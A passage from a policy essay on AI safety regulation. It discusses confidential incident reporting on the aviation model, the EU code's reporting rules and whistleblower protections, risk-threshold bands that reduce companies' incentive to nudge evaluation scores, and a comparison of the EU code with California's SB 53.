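Confidentiality hides failures from the people they endanger, which is a particular problem if a company can escape punishment for a careless act by reporting it. Aviation limits this problem by excluding accidents and deliberate violations from protection. An AI regulator could do the same, keep public reporting compulsory for incidents that harm outsiders, and publish the lessons from near misses without naming the company. The public would still not learn which company was involved, but without confidentiality it might not learn about the near miss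 at all.

Confidentiality would be harder to protect in AI. There are many thousands of pilots but only a handful of leading developers, so a detailed account of a near miss might identify the company. It is also unclear how much confidential reports contributed to aviation's safety record, since aircraft, training and air traffic control improved over the same period.

The European code gives some protection to companies that report serious incidents, since it recognises that reporting one is not an admission of wrongdoing. It also calls for information on patterns that may be connected to an incident, including near misses. An initial report is due within two days for serious disruption to critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. But these reports go to the AI Office, which can also fine the company. The code protects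 individuals more clearly. Companies may not retaliate against workers who give the authorities information about serious risks, if the workers reasonably believe the information is true. The experts who led the drafting also wanted the AI Office to set up a dedicated whistleblower channel that allowed anonymous communication.

Regulators could apply the same separation to evaluations by punishing a developer for hiding or misreporting a score, but never for the score itself. Even so, no reporting rule can remove the cost of safeguards or a delayed release, so the developer would still have some reason to prefer a test it was sure to pass.

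### Using ranges

Gasper mentions Kievelitz's 1996 proposal that donors and recipients agree on general objectives and "target corridors" instead of precise targets. A project could then adapt within the corridor without renegotiating its target or declaring failure, but Gasper gives no evidence on how well corridors work.

A wide enough range is easy to hit, so the scoring has to penalise width. For a range that should contain the result 80% of the time, one standard method adds the range's width to ten times the distance by which the result falls outside it. Lower scores are better.

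| Forecast range | Width | Distance outside the range | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 20,000 | 20,000 | 0 | 20,000 |
| 6,000 to 10,000 | 4,000 | 500 | 9,000 |
| 9,000 to 10,000 | 1,000 | 3,500 | 36,000 |

The middle forecast does best even though it missed, because it was fairly narrow and nearly right. The first was almost certain to be right but gave the donor almost no information.

Developers could replace the single line between safe and dangerous levels of an ability with a range. A developer might treat scores below 30% as safe and scores above 60% as dangerous, and promise more testing for anything in between. It would then be committed in advance to a response when its evaluators, like Anthropic's, can't tell whether a model has crossed a threshold.

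The band would also give companies less reason to nudge a score. Suppose full safeguards cost $20 million and extra testing costs $5 million. With a single line at 50%, a company saves $20 million by getting a score down from 51% to 49%. With the band, the same change saves nothing. A small change near the band's upper edge of 60% could still save $15 million, and one near its lower edge of 30% could save $5 million. The band would also need a time limit, or a company could leave its model there indefinitely and describe the result as inconclusive.

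### How current rules compare

The European code contains parts of most of these rules, while California's SB 53 leaves more to the developer.

| Rule | Evidence for it | Main weakness | European code | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward honest forecasts | Sound in theory; reportedly failed in Soviet practice | The developer can influence the result | Requires forecasts of when models will reach higher risk tiers | Left to the developer |
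| Plant faults | Experiments reveal large differences in what evaluators miss | Planted faults may not resemble natural ones | Lists model organisms among possible evaluation methods | Left to the developer |
| Measure function, and measure again | World Bank results often faded after projects ended | A company may set the level very low | Measurable risk tiers; regular updates for the most capable models | Developer chooses its thresholds |
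| Log revisions with old and new results | Readers can trace changes; effect on behaviour unknown | May discourage useful corrections | Changelog with reasons | New version and reasons within 30 days |
| Separate lessons from penalties | Long use in aviation; effect on safety hard to isolate | Few developers, so anonymity is difficult | Reporting is no admission of wrongdoing, but the AI Office can impose fines | Critical incidents reported to the state within 15 days |
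| Use ranges | Little beyond the proposal itself | A wide range is an easy target | Allows ranges in forecasts; requires a safety margin | Left to the developer |

The code's drafters recommended regular reviews, for example every two years. These reviews could also score past forecasts or report results against old thresholds, and regulators would not have to agree on exactly where danger begins.

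A developer could also include some of the European requirements in its American framework. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) draws mainly on the code and secondarily on SB 53, which suggests that one document could serve both. But combining them might make the developer's European promises enforceable in California too, which would give its lawyers a reason to keep the documents separate.
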